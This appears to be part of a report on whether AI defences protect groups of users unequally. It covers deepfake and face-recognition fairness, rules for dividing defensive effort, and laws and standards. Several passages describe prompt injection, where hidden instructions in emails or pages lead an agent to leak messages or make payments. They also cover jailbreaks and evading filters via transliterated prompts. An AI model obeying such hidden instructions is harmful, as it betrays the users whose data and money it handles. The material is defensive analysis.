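Criminals can also clone a voice to deceive a bank or a relative over the phone. *DeepFense* (2026) compares laboratory detectors trained on two collections of real and fake speech, the older ASVspoof 2019 and the newer CodecFake. The table shows the equal error rate (in per cent), the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common. All four detectors use the same final classifier, but each uses a different network to process the sound.

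| Sound network | ASVspoof training, women | ASVspoof training, men | CodecFake training, women | CodecFake training, men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wav2Vec2 | 25.7 | 18.3 | 14.2 | 16.2 |
| HuBERT | 44.7 | 32.1 | 13.4 | 15.5 |
| WavLM | 45.5 | 34.7 | 17.1 | 17.4 |
| EAT | 58.4 | 57.8 | 13.5 | 18.2 |

Detectors performed worse for women when trained on the older data and worse for men when trained on the newer data. *DeepFense* attributes the reversal to the imbalance in CodecFake, where women speak in 81% of recordings. This is plausible, but the two collections also contain different kinds of fakes, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Balancing a dataset by sex may not remove the disparity. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes an earlier study that found higher accuracy for women's voices on a balanced dataset.

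These error rates use a separate threshold for each sex. A real system would normally use one threshold for everybody, which could widen the gap. An overall equal error rate can also hide differences between the sexes. According to *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a previous test of one detector found persistent disparities on five fairness measures that its overall rate had concealed.

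The amount of data available for a language doesn't fully explain how well detectors work on it. Of 23 languages, German was the hardest for detectors trained on CodecFake, with error rates of 29–36%, while Maltese and Estonian were easy. Irish had an error rate of about 6% with Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT but 43% with EAT.

### Tools that hide a face from recognition

Some people, such as activists or survivors of abuse, need to share photographs without being identified by face recognition. They can defend themselves with tools that obscure the face, which makes the recognition system the attacker. In *FairDeFace*, Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues (2025) ran more than 500 laboratory experiments on seven such tools. One of their test sets has 100 women and 100 men from each of four racial groups, with 25 photographs of each person.

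Some tools failed to produce a protected version of many photographs, especially those of Asian women and Black men. Many tools have to find the face before they can alter it, so a biased face detector leaves some people unprotected.

The protected pictures also varied in quality. Fawkes, which makes barely visible changes to a photograph, protected people poorly even at strong settings. Good recognition systems use the whole face, but Fawkes often changed only a few features, or irrelevant ones. This mismatch was worse for some groups. DeepPrivacy2, which replaces the face with a generated one, worked much better.

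Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues found that people whom recognition systems identify poorly aren't always easier to hide. They cite earlier work by Rosenberg and colleagues in which minority groups needed larger, more visible alterations to get the same protection. The size of the disparities depended more on the tool and the recognition system than on the set of photographs, so a tool that protects someone from one system may not protect them from another.

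## Deciding how much protection each group gets

An operator with limited staff, money and computing power can't give every group the best possible defence, so it has to decide how to divide these resources among groups. A team that only tries to lower the average attack rate is already using one rule for dividing them.

### Five rules and one budget

Suppose that group A makes up 90% of a service's users and group B the other 10%, and that the operator has 300 hours to spend on defences. Without any work, 40% of attacks succeed against either group. After h hours of work on a group, the success rate is

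A: 0.4 × e^(−h/100)

B: 0.4 × e^(−h/200)

The same progress takes twice as long for group B, perhaps because few testers speak the group's language. We assume for now that every user faces one attack and every successful attack does the same harm.

| Rule | Hours for A | Hours for B | Success against A | Success against B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least total harm | 293 | 7 | 2.1% | 38.6% | 5.8% |
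| Equal effort for each group | 150 | 150 | 8.9% | 18.9% | 9.9% |
| Equal risk | 100 | 200 | 14.7% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Best outcome for the worst-served group | 100 | 200 | 14.7% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Least total harm, with at most 25% for B | 206 | 94 | 5.1% | 25.0% | 7.1% |

### Least total harm

To minimise total harm, the operator gives each hour to the group where it prevents more successful attacks. At first, an hour spent on A prevents 18 times as many as an hour spent on B, because A has nine times as many users and responds twice as fast. This advantage shrinks as A's defences improve, but it lasts for 100 × ln 18, or about 289 hours, so B would get nothing if the budget were smaller than that.

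The rule minimizes the number of victims, counting each equally regardless of group. But group B gets almost no protection because it is small and hard to protect, though neither fact makes an attack less harmful to its members.

The answer changes if attacks on B do more damage, for instance because its members include dissidents who could be imprisoned after a leak. If each successful attack on B counts five times as much as one on A, then under the same rule B gets 115 hours and its attack rate falls to 23%. Some disagreements that appear to be about fairness are therefore about how much harm each attack does.

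### Equal effort

Equal effort is the easiest rule to check because an auditor only has to count the hours spent on each group. The auditor doesn't have to measure how often attacks succeed in each group, which is unreliable when groups are small. But under this rule, attacks on group B still succeed about twice as often as attacks on group A.

"Equal" is also ambiguous, because it can mean equal hours per user or per group. Equal hours per user would give A 270 hours and B 30. Attacks would then succeed 2.7% of the time against A and 34.4% against B, which is close to the result of minimising total harm. With equal hours per group, the split depends on how the operator defines the groups. If A consists of two languages and the operator counts them separately, B's share falls from a half to a third.

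### Equal risk and levelling down

Under equal risk, belonging to B no longer makes a person easier to attack. This suits a service that promises everybody the same safety, but it increases total harm. Per 1,000 users, moving from least total harm to equal risk prevents about 24 successful attacks on B and allows about 113 more on A.

That is a harsh trade, but B does gain from A's loss. Equal risk can also demand losses that help nobody. Suppose the operator can find only 50 hours of testers who speak B's language. B's rate then can't fall below 31%, so equal risk would require spending just 25 hours on A and leaving the other 225 unused. The rule of doing the best for the worst-served group doesn't require this waste. Once B has its 50 hours, the operator can spend the remaining 250 on A and cut A's rate to 3.3%. (Strictly, the rule is indifferent to what happens to A, so it needs a second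 step: do the best for the next group too.)

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to levelling down of this kind. They argue that many fairness methods level down by default because these methods measure only the gap between groups. In cancer screening, for example, a method could equalise detection rates by missing more cancers in the group with the better rate. They also argue that levelling down shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, weakens solidarity and adds to stigma.

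Philosophers debated this objection long before it came up in machine learning. Derek Parfit argued that anyone who thinks equality is good in itself must say that harming the better-off improves things in one way, even when it benefits nobody. Larry Temkin and other egalitarians accept this but deny that it makes the harm right, because equality is one of several values and the losses can outweigh it. Egalitarians can therefore keep equality as an ideal, but this reply doesn't justify leaving 225 hours unused.

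A more practical reply is that the majority has a reason to demand better protection for everyone when it is equally vulnerable. If attacks also succeeded against 31% of A's users, the operator would probably find more testers for B quickly. That might work for a government service with no competitors, but A's users could leave a commercial one. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice, and that fair machine learning researchers don't collect the evidence needed to justify it.

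### A floor under everyone

Their alternative is a "minimum rate constraint", which sets a minimum level of performance for every group. In the example, this means capping the attack success rate for each group. Reducing the rate for B to 25% takes 200 × ln 1.6, or 94 hours, and the operator can use the remaining hours to minimise total harm.

Per 1,000 users, the 25% ceiling prevents about 14 successful attacks on B and allows about 27 more on A, or about two for each one prevented. Tightening the ceiling to 14.7%, the equal-risk level, adds more than eight successful attacks on A for each additional one prevented on B. The 25% ceiling therefore achieves more than half of the reduction in attacks on B that equal risk would bring, with less than a quarter of the increase in attacks on A.

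Somebody has to choose the number for this rule, and nothing in the example makes 25% a better choice than 20%. The rule also ignores any gap that remains once every group meets the floor. In the example, attacks on B still succeed five times as often as attacks on A. Meeting a floor can also take more hours than the operator has. A ceiling of 10% for both groups would take 416 hours. Still, a published floor is a commitment that outsiders can test, and because it applies to each group, a good average can't hide a failure to protect one of them.

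### When attackers can choose the weakest group

The averages above are valid only if attackers choose targets in proportion to each group's size. That assumption is reasonable for fraud against random account holders, but not when anyone can attack through a group's language, as with the Bangla prompts that a translation program rewrote in Latin letters. In such cases, attackers can use whichever language has the weakest safeguards.

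If all attackers go through B, the original plan, which was meant to minimise harm, lets 38.6% of attacks succeed, while the equal-risk plan lets 14.7% succeed. If more than about 9% of attackers always go through B and the rest attack in proportion to group size, the plan with the 25% ceiling has a lower overall attack success rate than the original plan. Above about 43%, the equal-risk plan has the lowest rate of the three.

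This is a strong argument for protecting small groups well, and it doesn't depend on any view about fairness. It also weakens part of the levelling-down objection. Better protection for group A normally takes nothing from group B, but it makes B less safe if it drives attackers towards B.

### A fairness budget inside training

Developers can also write a limit on inequality into the training of a model. Rivas and Frank did this with the Adult Income census records, training classifiers to identify high earners while resisting attacks. Their objective is to

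minimise the average loss on attacked records, subject to (p̄_men − p̄_women)² ≤ τ

where p̄ is the average probability of high income that the model gives to a group, and τ is the fairness budget. A budget of 0.015 allows the two averages to differ by √0.015, or about 12 percentage points.

Training enforces the limit with a penalty. Writing g for the squared gap minus τ, each update reduces

loss on attacked records + λg + (μ/2) × max(g, 0)²

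After each pass through the data, the weight λ rises if the gap exceeds the budget. Otherwise it falls, but never below zero. The other weight, μ, doubles if the excess isn't shrinking fast enough. The developer chooses an acceptable gap and the procedure finds the weights, so the developer doesn't have to guess how heavily to weight fairness.

The experiment used 45,222 records and two kinds of model, logistic regression and a small neural network. Neither used a person's sex when making predictions. The attacker could change six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each. The table shows results under this attack, averaged over three runs. Rows marked "with budget" use a budget of 0.015. The last two columns give the figure for men minus that for women, in percentage points.

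| Model and training | Balanced accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Gap in share predicted to be high earners | Gap in true-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic, ordinary | 64.1 | 14.3 | 23.9 | +14.0 |
| Logistic, adversarial | 71.9 | 2.4 | 19.2 | +16.1 |
| Logistic, adversarial with budget | 67.3 | 1.9 | 9.2 | −2.7 |
| Network, ordinary | 62.8 | 18.6 | 24.2 | +6.4 |
| Network, adversarial | 74.2 | 3.3 | 18.9 | +9.9 |
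| Network, adversarial with budget | 71.1 | 3.0 | 9.6 | −9.8 |

With adversarial training, the attack widened the gap in predictions by less than a point instead of about 5. But adversarial training hardly changed the gap of nearly 19 points that existed without any attack. Adding the budget cut the gap under attack by about half and lowered balanced accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Both models were more accurate under attack than with ordinary training.

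With the budget, the model identified a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, the opposite of the earlier result. Tightening the budget further widened this gap. At a budget of 0.005, the logistic model predicted high income for almost the same share of men and women (a gap of 0.25 points), but its true-positive rate was 20 points higher for women and its balanced accuracy had fallen to 59%. The network's true-positive rate was 22.5 points higher for women.

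The exact point of reversal is uncertain, because it varied between runs and 6 of the 24 individual series never crossed zero. The figure of −2.7 in the table has a standard deviation of 5.1, so it doesn't show that either sex did better at that budget.

### Why equality on one measure can hide inequality on another

Suppose 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women are high earners, and a model must pick 20 people from each group as high earners. Even a model that ranks everyone perfectly will find 20 of the 30 high-earning men, or 67%. It will find all 10 high-earning women and wrongly pick 10 women who are not high earners. The model picks the same share of each group, but its true-positive rates differ by 33 percentage points.

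Rivas and Frank's theorem describes this exactly. For each group, let π be the share of true high earners, T the true-positive rate, F the false-positive rate and P the share predicted to be high earners. Then P = πT + (1 − π)F, and subtracting the women's equation from the men's gives

P_m − P_w = π_m(T_m − T_w) + (1 − π_m)(F_m − F_w) + (π_m − π_w)(T_w − F_w)

In the example, the three terms are −10, −7.8 and +17.8 points, which add up to zero. A fairness limit on P controls only the total, so large differences can remain if they cancel out.

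The second part of the theorem is that when the gap in P is zero, the gap in T can be anything from −100 to +100 points, even if both groups contain the same share of high earners. In one extreme case, half of each group are high earners, and the model picks every high-earning man and every woman who isn't a high earner. It picks half of each group but finds all of the high-earning men and none of the high-earning women. A safety filter could fail in the same way by blocking equal shares of messages in two languages while catching all the abuse in one and none in the other.

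The third part gives the condition for a reversal. If the men's true-positive rate starts e points higher, the women's rate overtakes it exactly when it rises by more than e points relative to the men's. In the logistic model, e was 17.3 on records without an attack. The budget raised the women's rate by 4.5 points and lowered the men's by 15.8, a relative rise of 20.3 points, so the women's rate ended up 3 points higher.

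Those figures also show levelling down. The share of men whom the logistic model predicted to be high earners fell by 8.4 percentage points, while the share of women rose by only 1, so the fall among men accounted for about nine-tenths of the narrowing. In the network, it accounted for nearly four-fifths. Whether this matters depends on how the prediction is used. If it decides who gets a loan, far more men would lose loans than women would gain them.

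The study shows that a developer can combine a fairness limit with adversarial training, but it has three important limitations. The attack used in training could change a field by only 0.1 standard deviations, a third of what the test attack allowed. The study didn't test a fairness limit with ordinary training, so the effect of combining the two is unclear. The fairness limit applies to differences in predictions, not in how often attacks succeed, so it doesn't allocate protection directly. To do that, a developer could replace it with a ceiling on each group's robust error, the training equivalent of the 25% ceiling for B. The worst-class methods used in image classification come closer to the rule of doing the best for the worst-served group.

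### Separate thresholds

An operator that can't retrain a model can still change the threshold at which it blocks something. Suppose a filter gives the probability p that a message is harmful, letting a harmful message through costs M, and blocking a harmless one costs F. Blocking is worthwhile when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, that is, when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does four times as much harm as a wrongful block, the best threshold is 20% for every group whose probabilities are accurate. The two reasons to set separate thresholds are therefore to correct scores that are systematically too high or too low for a group, and to reflect a judgement that the relative harms differ between groups.

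OpenAI makes the second kind of judgement about teenagers. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI applies stricter thresholds to users it believes may be under 18, including for sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a wrongful block for a teenager, the best threshold falls from 20% to 10%. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

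Such policies depend on assigning people to the right group. A company that mistakes an adult for a teenager will block too much, and one that mistakes a teenager for an adult will protect them too little. Setting thresholds by language avoids guessing who a person is, but attackers can switch to the language with the most permissive threshold. Setting them by race or sex may be unlawful and would require data that most operators don't have.

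A separate threshold also cannot help where the filter barely distinguishes harmful messages from harmless ones, as is the case for Arabic and for Hindi written in Latin letters.

### Human reviewers and testers

People who speak the language can fill that gap, but the worst filters create the most work for them. Suppose a filter scores messages from 0 to 100 and sends anything between 40 and 60 to a reviewer. In one language, harmless messages average 30 and harmful ones 60, both with a standard deviation of 10, so 16% of harmless messages go to a reviewer. In another, the averages are 45 and 50, and 62% do. Reviewers in the second language face about four times as many harmless messages and will fall behind if the operator assigns staff by the number of users.

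Reviewers who see only uncertain cases also miss the filter's high-confidence errors. An operator can find these by having reviewers check a random sample of messages in every language, including messages that the filter passed. Review works best for posts and appeals that can wait, and is less useful in a live chatbot conversation, where the user expects an answer in seconds.

The worked example applies directly to dividing testers' hours, except that no operator knows the two curves in advance. An operator could spend 50 hours on each group and measure the results. In the example, A's rate would fall to 24% and B's to 31%. With 100 test attacks per group, a 7-point difference is about what chance could produce, so the operator couldn't tell that B needs more work for the same progress. With 400 attacks per group, the difference would be just about detectable.

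The smooth curves are also a simplification. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to find. Hours of testing reduce risk only if developers then fix what the testers find, and the fixes also work against similar attacks.

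Participants in such a competition also choose what to attack, so their effort won't necessarily go where users most need it. An operator that wants more tests in Twi or Hausa would have to recruit testers for them or offer a higher reward.

### Cheaper and dearer models

Developers sell models at several prices, and customers who choose a cheaper one may get weaker protection as well as weaker performance. The best public evidence is about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. An agent that follows the hidden instructions might forward a user's private messages or make a payment.

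The table compares models of different prices from the same developer and generation. Each figure is an attack success rate in per cent, so lower is better. "Within 15 tries" is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works.

| Models and test | Cheapest | Middle | Dearest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5, public competition, per try | Haiku 1.3 | Sonnet 1.0 | Opus 0.5 |
| Claude 5.5, Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 tries | Haiku 7.1 | – | Opus 1.0 |
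| Claude 5, Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 tries | – | Sonnet 5.9 | Opus 2.0 |
| Claude 5, coding, per try | – | Sonnet 0.31 | Opus 0.56 |
| Claude 5, web browsing, per try | – | Sonnet 0.9 | Opus 3.7 |
| GPT-5.6, Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 tries | Luna 43.9 | Terra 30.4 | Sol 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6, OpenAI's own test, per try | Luna 2.9 | Terra 3.3 | Sol 3.8 |

The first row comes from Dziemian and colleagues. Anthropic (2026) published the Claude 5.5 figures on its Transparency Hub. The Claude 5 figures and the GPT-5.6 benchmark results come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, and the last row comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

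More expensive models did better in the competition and on the benchmark that the security company Gray Swan developed from it. Cheaper models did better in the other three tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a further test in which the mid-priced model, Terra, had the highest robustness score, at 0.946, compared with 0.910 for Sol and 0.897 for Luna. So more expensive models often resist prompt injection better, but not reliably.

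The disagreement is partly due to differences in the tests' methods. Gray Swan's benchmark reuses attacks that had succeeded against many models. Anthropic's coding test uses an automated attacker that practised on earlier Claude models, and OpenAI's own test uses an attacker that OpenAI also used to train GPT-5.6's defences. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, so its figures for GPT-5.6 may reflect those safeguards as well as the models.

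A model's age can matter more than its price. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of a successful attack within 15 tries was 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% for Haiku 5.5, a much larger gap than between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Haiku 4.5's rate of 1.3% per try in the competition would imply only about 18% over 15 independent tries, so it was a poor guide to how the model would withstand carefully selected attacks. The type of task also matters, since Haiku 5.5's rate was 0.2% for coding and 24.4% for operating a computer through the screen.

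*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that small open models followed hidden instructions 4.2% of the time, large open models 1.2%, and both medium-sized open models and closed models 0.6%. Some low rates only show that a model failed before producing usable output. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) suggests that better resistance could justify the higher price of established companies' models. This is reasonable advice for a business, but it leaves customers who can't pay that price with the weaker defence.

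### Protective modes and who gets them

Safeguards around a model can remove much of the difference in how well models resist attacks. Anthropic's auto mode checks incoming content for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. In a web-browsing test, attacks on the older Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.08% with auto mode. No attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 with auto mode on, but the test had only 129 scenarios, so attacks could still succeed in about 2% of scenarios. If a developer gives such a mode to everyone, it can close the gap by raising protection for the less protected users.

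Users' safeguards depend on which product they use. Anthropic checks for hidden instructions in many of its products but offers auto mode only in some. People who use Claude through another company's app may miss protections that Anthropic adds to its own. For example, when users shared pictures of themselves, Opus 5.5 was more likely than its predecessor to judge their bodies, such as whether a waist was slim enough for modelling. Anthropic reduced this on claude.ai by giving the model standing instructions, but outside developers would have to write their own instructions.

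A user's plan can affect their protection indirectly. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, a smaller "mini" model took over once a user reached a usage limit, so people on plans with low limits would be switched sooner. When GPT-5.6's safeguards block a request, the user can retry it on a less capable model. The GPT-5.6 system card also describes new classifiers that can interrupt unsafe answers from Sol and Terra, but it doesn't name Luna. These classifiers mainly prevent misuse, and a weaker model may need them less, so Luna's users wouldn't necessarily be less safe without them.

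A cheaper model isn't always more dangerous in ordinary use, either. OpenAI measured how often its agents caused unintended outcomes at work, such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks. Under its usual rules on asking for confirmation, the rate was 7.2% for Luna, 5.7% for Terra and 8.0% for Sol.

There is therefore little evidence that customers get unequal protection because of what they pay. In June 2026 VentureBeat compared what four large developers disclose about prompt injection and found differences that prevent a simple ranking. The figures above describe models, and none breaks down attack success by users' subscription plan, language or country. A company could publish such a breakdown by running its existing attack tests in several languages and with each plan's safeguards.

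## Laws, standards and official tests

None of the laws, standards and voluntary commitments below requires a company to test resistance to attack separately for each user group and publish the results. Some call for error rates by group or language, and others call for testing against attacks, but they rarely connect the two.

| Instrument | Applies to | Status | What it requires or advises on groups | Robustness by group? |
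| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Checks for bias in data, accuracy for specific groups | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Law, since August 2023 | Moderation accuracy in each official language (platforms only) | No, but the closest of the laws |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services hosting users' content, search services | Law, main duties since March 2025 | Attention to the user base | No |
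| New Delhi commitments | Companies that signed | Voluntary, February 2026 | Better tests across languages | No |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | AI developers | Advice, July 2026 | Results by language | Yes, for weapons and cyberattacks |
| NIST guidance | Anyone | Voluntary | Checks for bias | No |
| ISO/IEC 19795-10 | Testers of biometric systems | Voluntary, 2024 | Recognition errors by demographic group | No |
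| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Testers of spoofing detectors | Voluntary, 2023 edition | Results by type of attack | No |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could harm people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality among the threats to address.

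Article 10 doesn't mention attacks and Article 15 doesn't mention groups of people, so the closest link between the two subjects is in the documentation rules. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups. Annex IV requires the technical file to include accuracy by group. A provider could therefore give separate accuracy figures for men and women but a single robustness figure for everybody. A regulator might argue that "performance" includes performance under attack, or that weak protection for one group is a risk to fundamental rights that the provider has to manage under Article 9, but the Act doesn't explicitly state either.

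Many defences also fall outside the high-risk rules. Annex III exempts biometric verification that only confirms a person's claimed identity, and this exemption probably covers the face match in a bank's remote identity check. Chatbot filters and rate limits are not on the high-risk list either. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct adversarial testing, but it doesn't require the results to be broken down by language.

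The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

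The amendments left Articles 13 and 15 unchanged but confirmed that a system meeting certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This avoids duplicate work, but it also lets a provider deal with attacks under one law and bias under another.

### The missing standards

The Act leaves most of the detail to harmonised standards. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had finished only one harmonised standard, on quality management. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate requests, so the standards are likely to keep the Act's division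 between bias and attacks.

The draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, went out for public comment in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The draft on bias, prEN 18283, followed in October. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes what it would require of a provider:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.
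2. Choose a measure of bias for each risk and justify the choice.
3. Fix the acceptable error before testing.
4. Test the data and the system's output. (Tests of real-world outcomes are only a recommendation.)
5. Record all this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation.

Article 21 includes language as well as sex, race and colour, so providers would have to consider speakers of different languages. The published scope, in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers bias from data and algorithm design but doesn't mention attacks. A provider could choose the gap in attack success between user groups as one of its measures, but it could equally choose a measure that ignores attacks.

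The draft also requires the provider to prove that its system is acceptable, so the size of the test matters. Suppose two groups both have a true error rate of 10%, and the provider wants to show with 95% confidence that the second group's rate is no more than 5 percentage points above the first's. It needs about 450 cases from each group for an 80% chance of succeeding. If the rule only required the measured gap to stay below 5 points, a system that treated ten groups equally would fail nearly every time with 100 cases per group.

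Providers will share the bias profile with the authorities but not with the public. Most providers of high-risk systems in employment, credit and education will assess their own compliance, without an outside audit. The amended Act lets national equality bodies obtain the documentation through the market regulator when they need it for their work. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide from Equinet, the network of those bodies, lists ambiguous thresholds and the use of statistical evidence in court among the open challenges. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

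### Risk assessments by online platforms

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. The companies must consider how their moderation systems and any manipulation of the service affect those risks, and take account of regional and linguistic differences. Article 35 requires them to respond with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The first companies covered have had to comply since August 2023.

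Article 42 requires very large platforms to publish, twice a year, indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation for each official language of the member states. They must also say how many moderators they have for each language. A platform that misses far more abuse in Maltese than in German should therefore have to publish indicators that show the difference.

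The disclosures are hard to use. YouTube, for example, reported a recall of 0.15%. Platforms don't have to give figures for Arabic or Hindi, two of the languages in which guard models did worst, because neither is an official language of a member state. The figures also measure ordinary moderation, which may work much better than moderation of posts reworded to get past the filter.

The Act covers only risks within the EU. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 Amnesty International report that Meta's moderation failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. A European risk assessment wouldn't have to consider a failure like that.

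The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search services and services that host users' content. They had to complete their first assessments of illegal content by 16 March 2025, and their duties to protect users began the next day. The assessment must consider who uses the service. Services that children are likely to use must also consider each age group separately, as well as harmful content that particularly affects people with a certain characteristic.

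Under the codes of practice that the regulator, Ofcom, published in December 2024, large or riskier services should consider which languages their UK users need when they decide how to staff moderation. A company could do this by hiring Bengali-speaking moderators without measuring how well its automated filter works in Bengali.

### The New Delhi commitments

In February 2026, companies at an AI summit in India signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. One of the two commitments is to improve tests of AI systems across languages, cultures and local contexts. In *The Big Picture*, The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels, such as the Hiroshima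 AI Process Reporting Framework.

The commitment is voluntary, and a company could meet it with tests of general usefulness that involve no attacks. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it a massive step forward but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent researchers to run tests and companies to publish detailed results regularly. They also argue for testing a system in the specific way it will be used. Testers of a Tagalog chatbot that gives advice on reproductive health, for example, should ask it about reproductive health in Tagalog and know the social barriers that people in the Philippines face.

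### The Frontier Model Forum's advice

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and serious cyberattacks. It recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script where relevant, type of harm, attack method and disagreement between raters, instead of as one overall score. Of the documents covered here, it comes closest to recommending reporting robustness by user group.

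The brief also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. If a harmful request in Swahili gets through, the model may have failed to refuse it or a filter may have failed to catch it, and these failures need different fixes.

For weapons and cyberattacks, the central measure is "uplift", or how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. Testers therefore need a baseline for each language, such as what someone could find through a web search in that language. A model that repeats instructions already easy to find in Russian adds little for a Russian speaker.

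No developer can test all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages in depth, so the brief suggests three tiers. High-priority languages would get full tests, others would get basic tests, and languages with little data would get a minimum safety floor. Tests of attacks should cover more languages than tests of ordinary use, because an attacker can use any language, including one with few speakers.

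This advice is sound for preventing catastrophic misuse, but it is mainly about attackers and does not cover harmless requests. A developer could follow it by tightening its filters in poorly protected languages until they blocked much of what ordinary speakers wrote.

Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, recommend reporting results by language and measuring false positives as carefully as missed harm. They reviewed 37 sets of tests. Only 7 of the 27 safety sets focused on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 general-ability sets. Native speakers had written all the material for only 8 of the 37. Mustafa and Wu scored each set on nine features, and the totals ranged from 3 to 14 out of 18. These totals are approximate, since a second reviewer gave exactly the same score only 51% of the time, although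 92% of scores were within one point.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Their 2025 report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, covers two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The testers used more than 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards through prompting. A language model judged the responses, and people checked its judgments.

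According to the Frontier Model Forum's summary, safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, especially outside English, and the automated judge's verdicts differed substantially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

The second result casts doubt on many comparisons between languages. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers out of 1,000 in both English and Telugu, but the judge recognises 90 of them in English and only 60 in Telugu. The measured rates are 9% and 6%, so Telugu speakers seem better protected even though the true rates are equal. Sample size is also a problem. Dividing 6,000 prompts evenly among ten languages and five topics leaves 120 per combination, too few to detect small gaps.

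Another Singaporean agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, organised a contest in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to make language models produce stereotypes in regional languages. They succeeded more than 1,000 times. Contests like this are good for finding weaknesses that a translated English test would miss, but the number of successes isn't an attack success rate, which also depends on the number of attempts.

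### American guidance

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which defines the common types of attack, is voluntary guidance. It warns that a system optimised for accuracy alone tends to be less robust and less fair, and that optimising for robustness may reduce both accuracy and fairness. Organisations may have to decide which to prioritise. The guidance doesn't set a method for measuring the trade-off by group. The 2023 version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework treats security and bias as separate things to evaluate, much as the AI Act does.

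### Biometric standards

ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, sets out how to measure and report differences between demographic groups in biometric enrolment and recognition. It was still a working draft when Biometric Update's *Standard for measuring face biometrics bias coming* reported on it in 2022. The standard covers how often a system mistakes one person for another, a basic form of under-protection, but not how well it detects masks or deepfakes.

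ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers spoofing tests. Testers report the share of attacks that a system misses separately for each type, such as printed photographs or silicone masks, because an average could hide a type that nearly always works. The same reasoning applies to groups of people, so a laboratory could combine the two standards and report the results for each type of attack by group, though this would require a much larger test.

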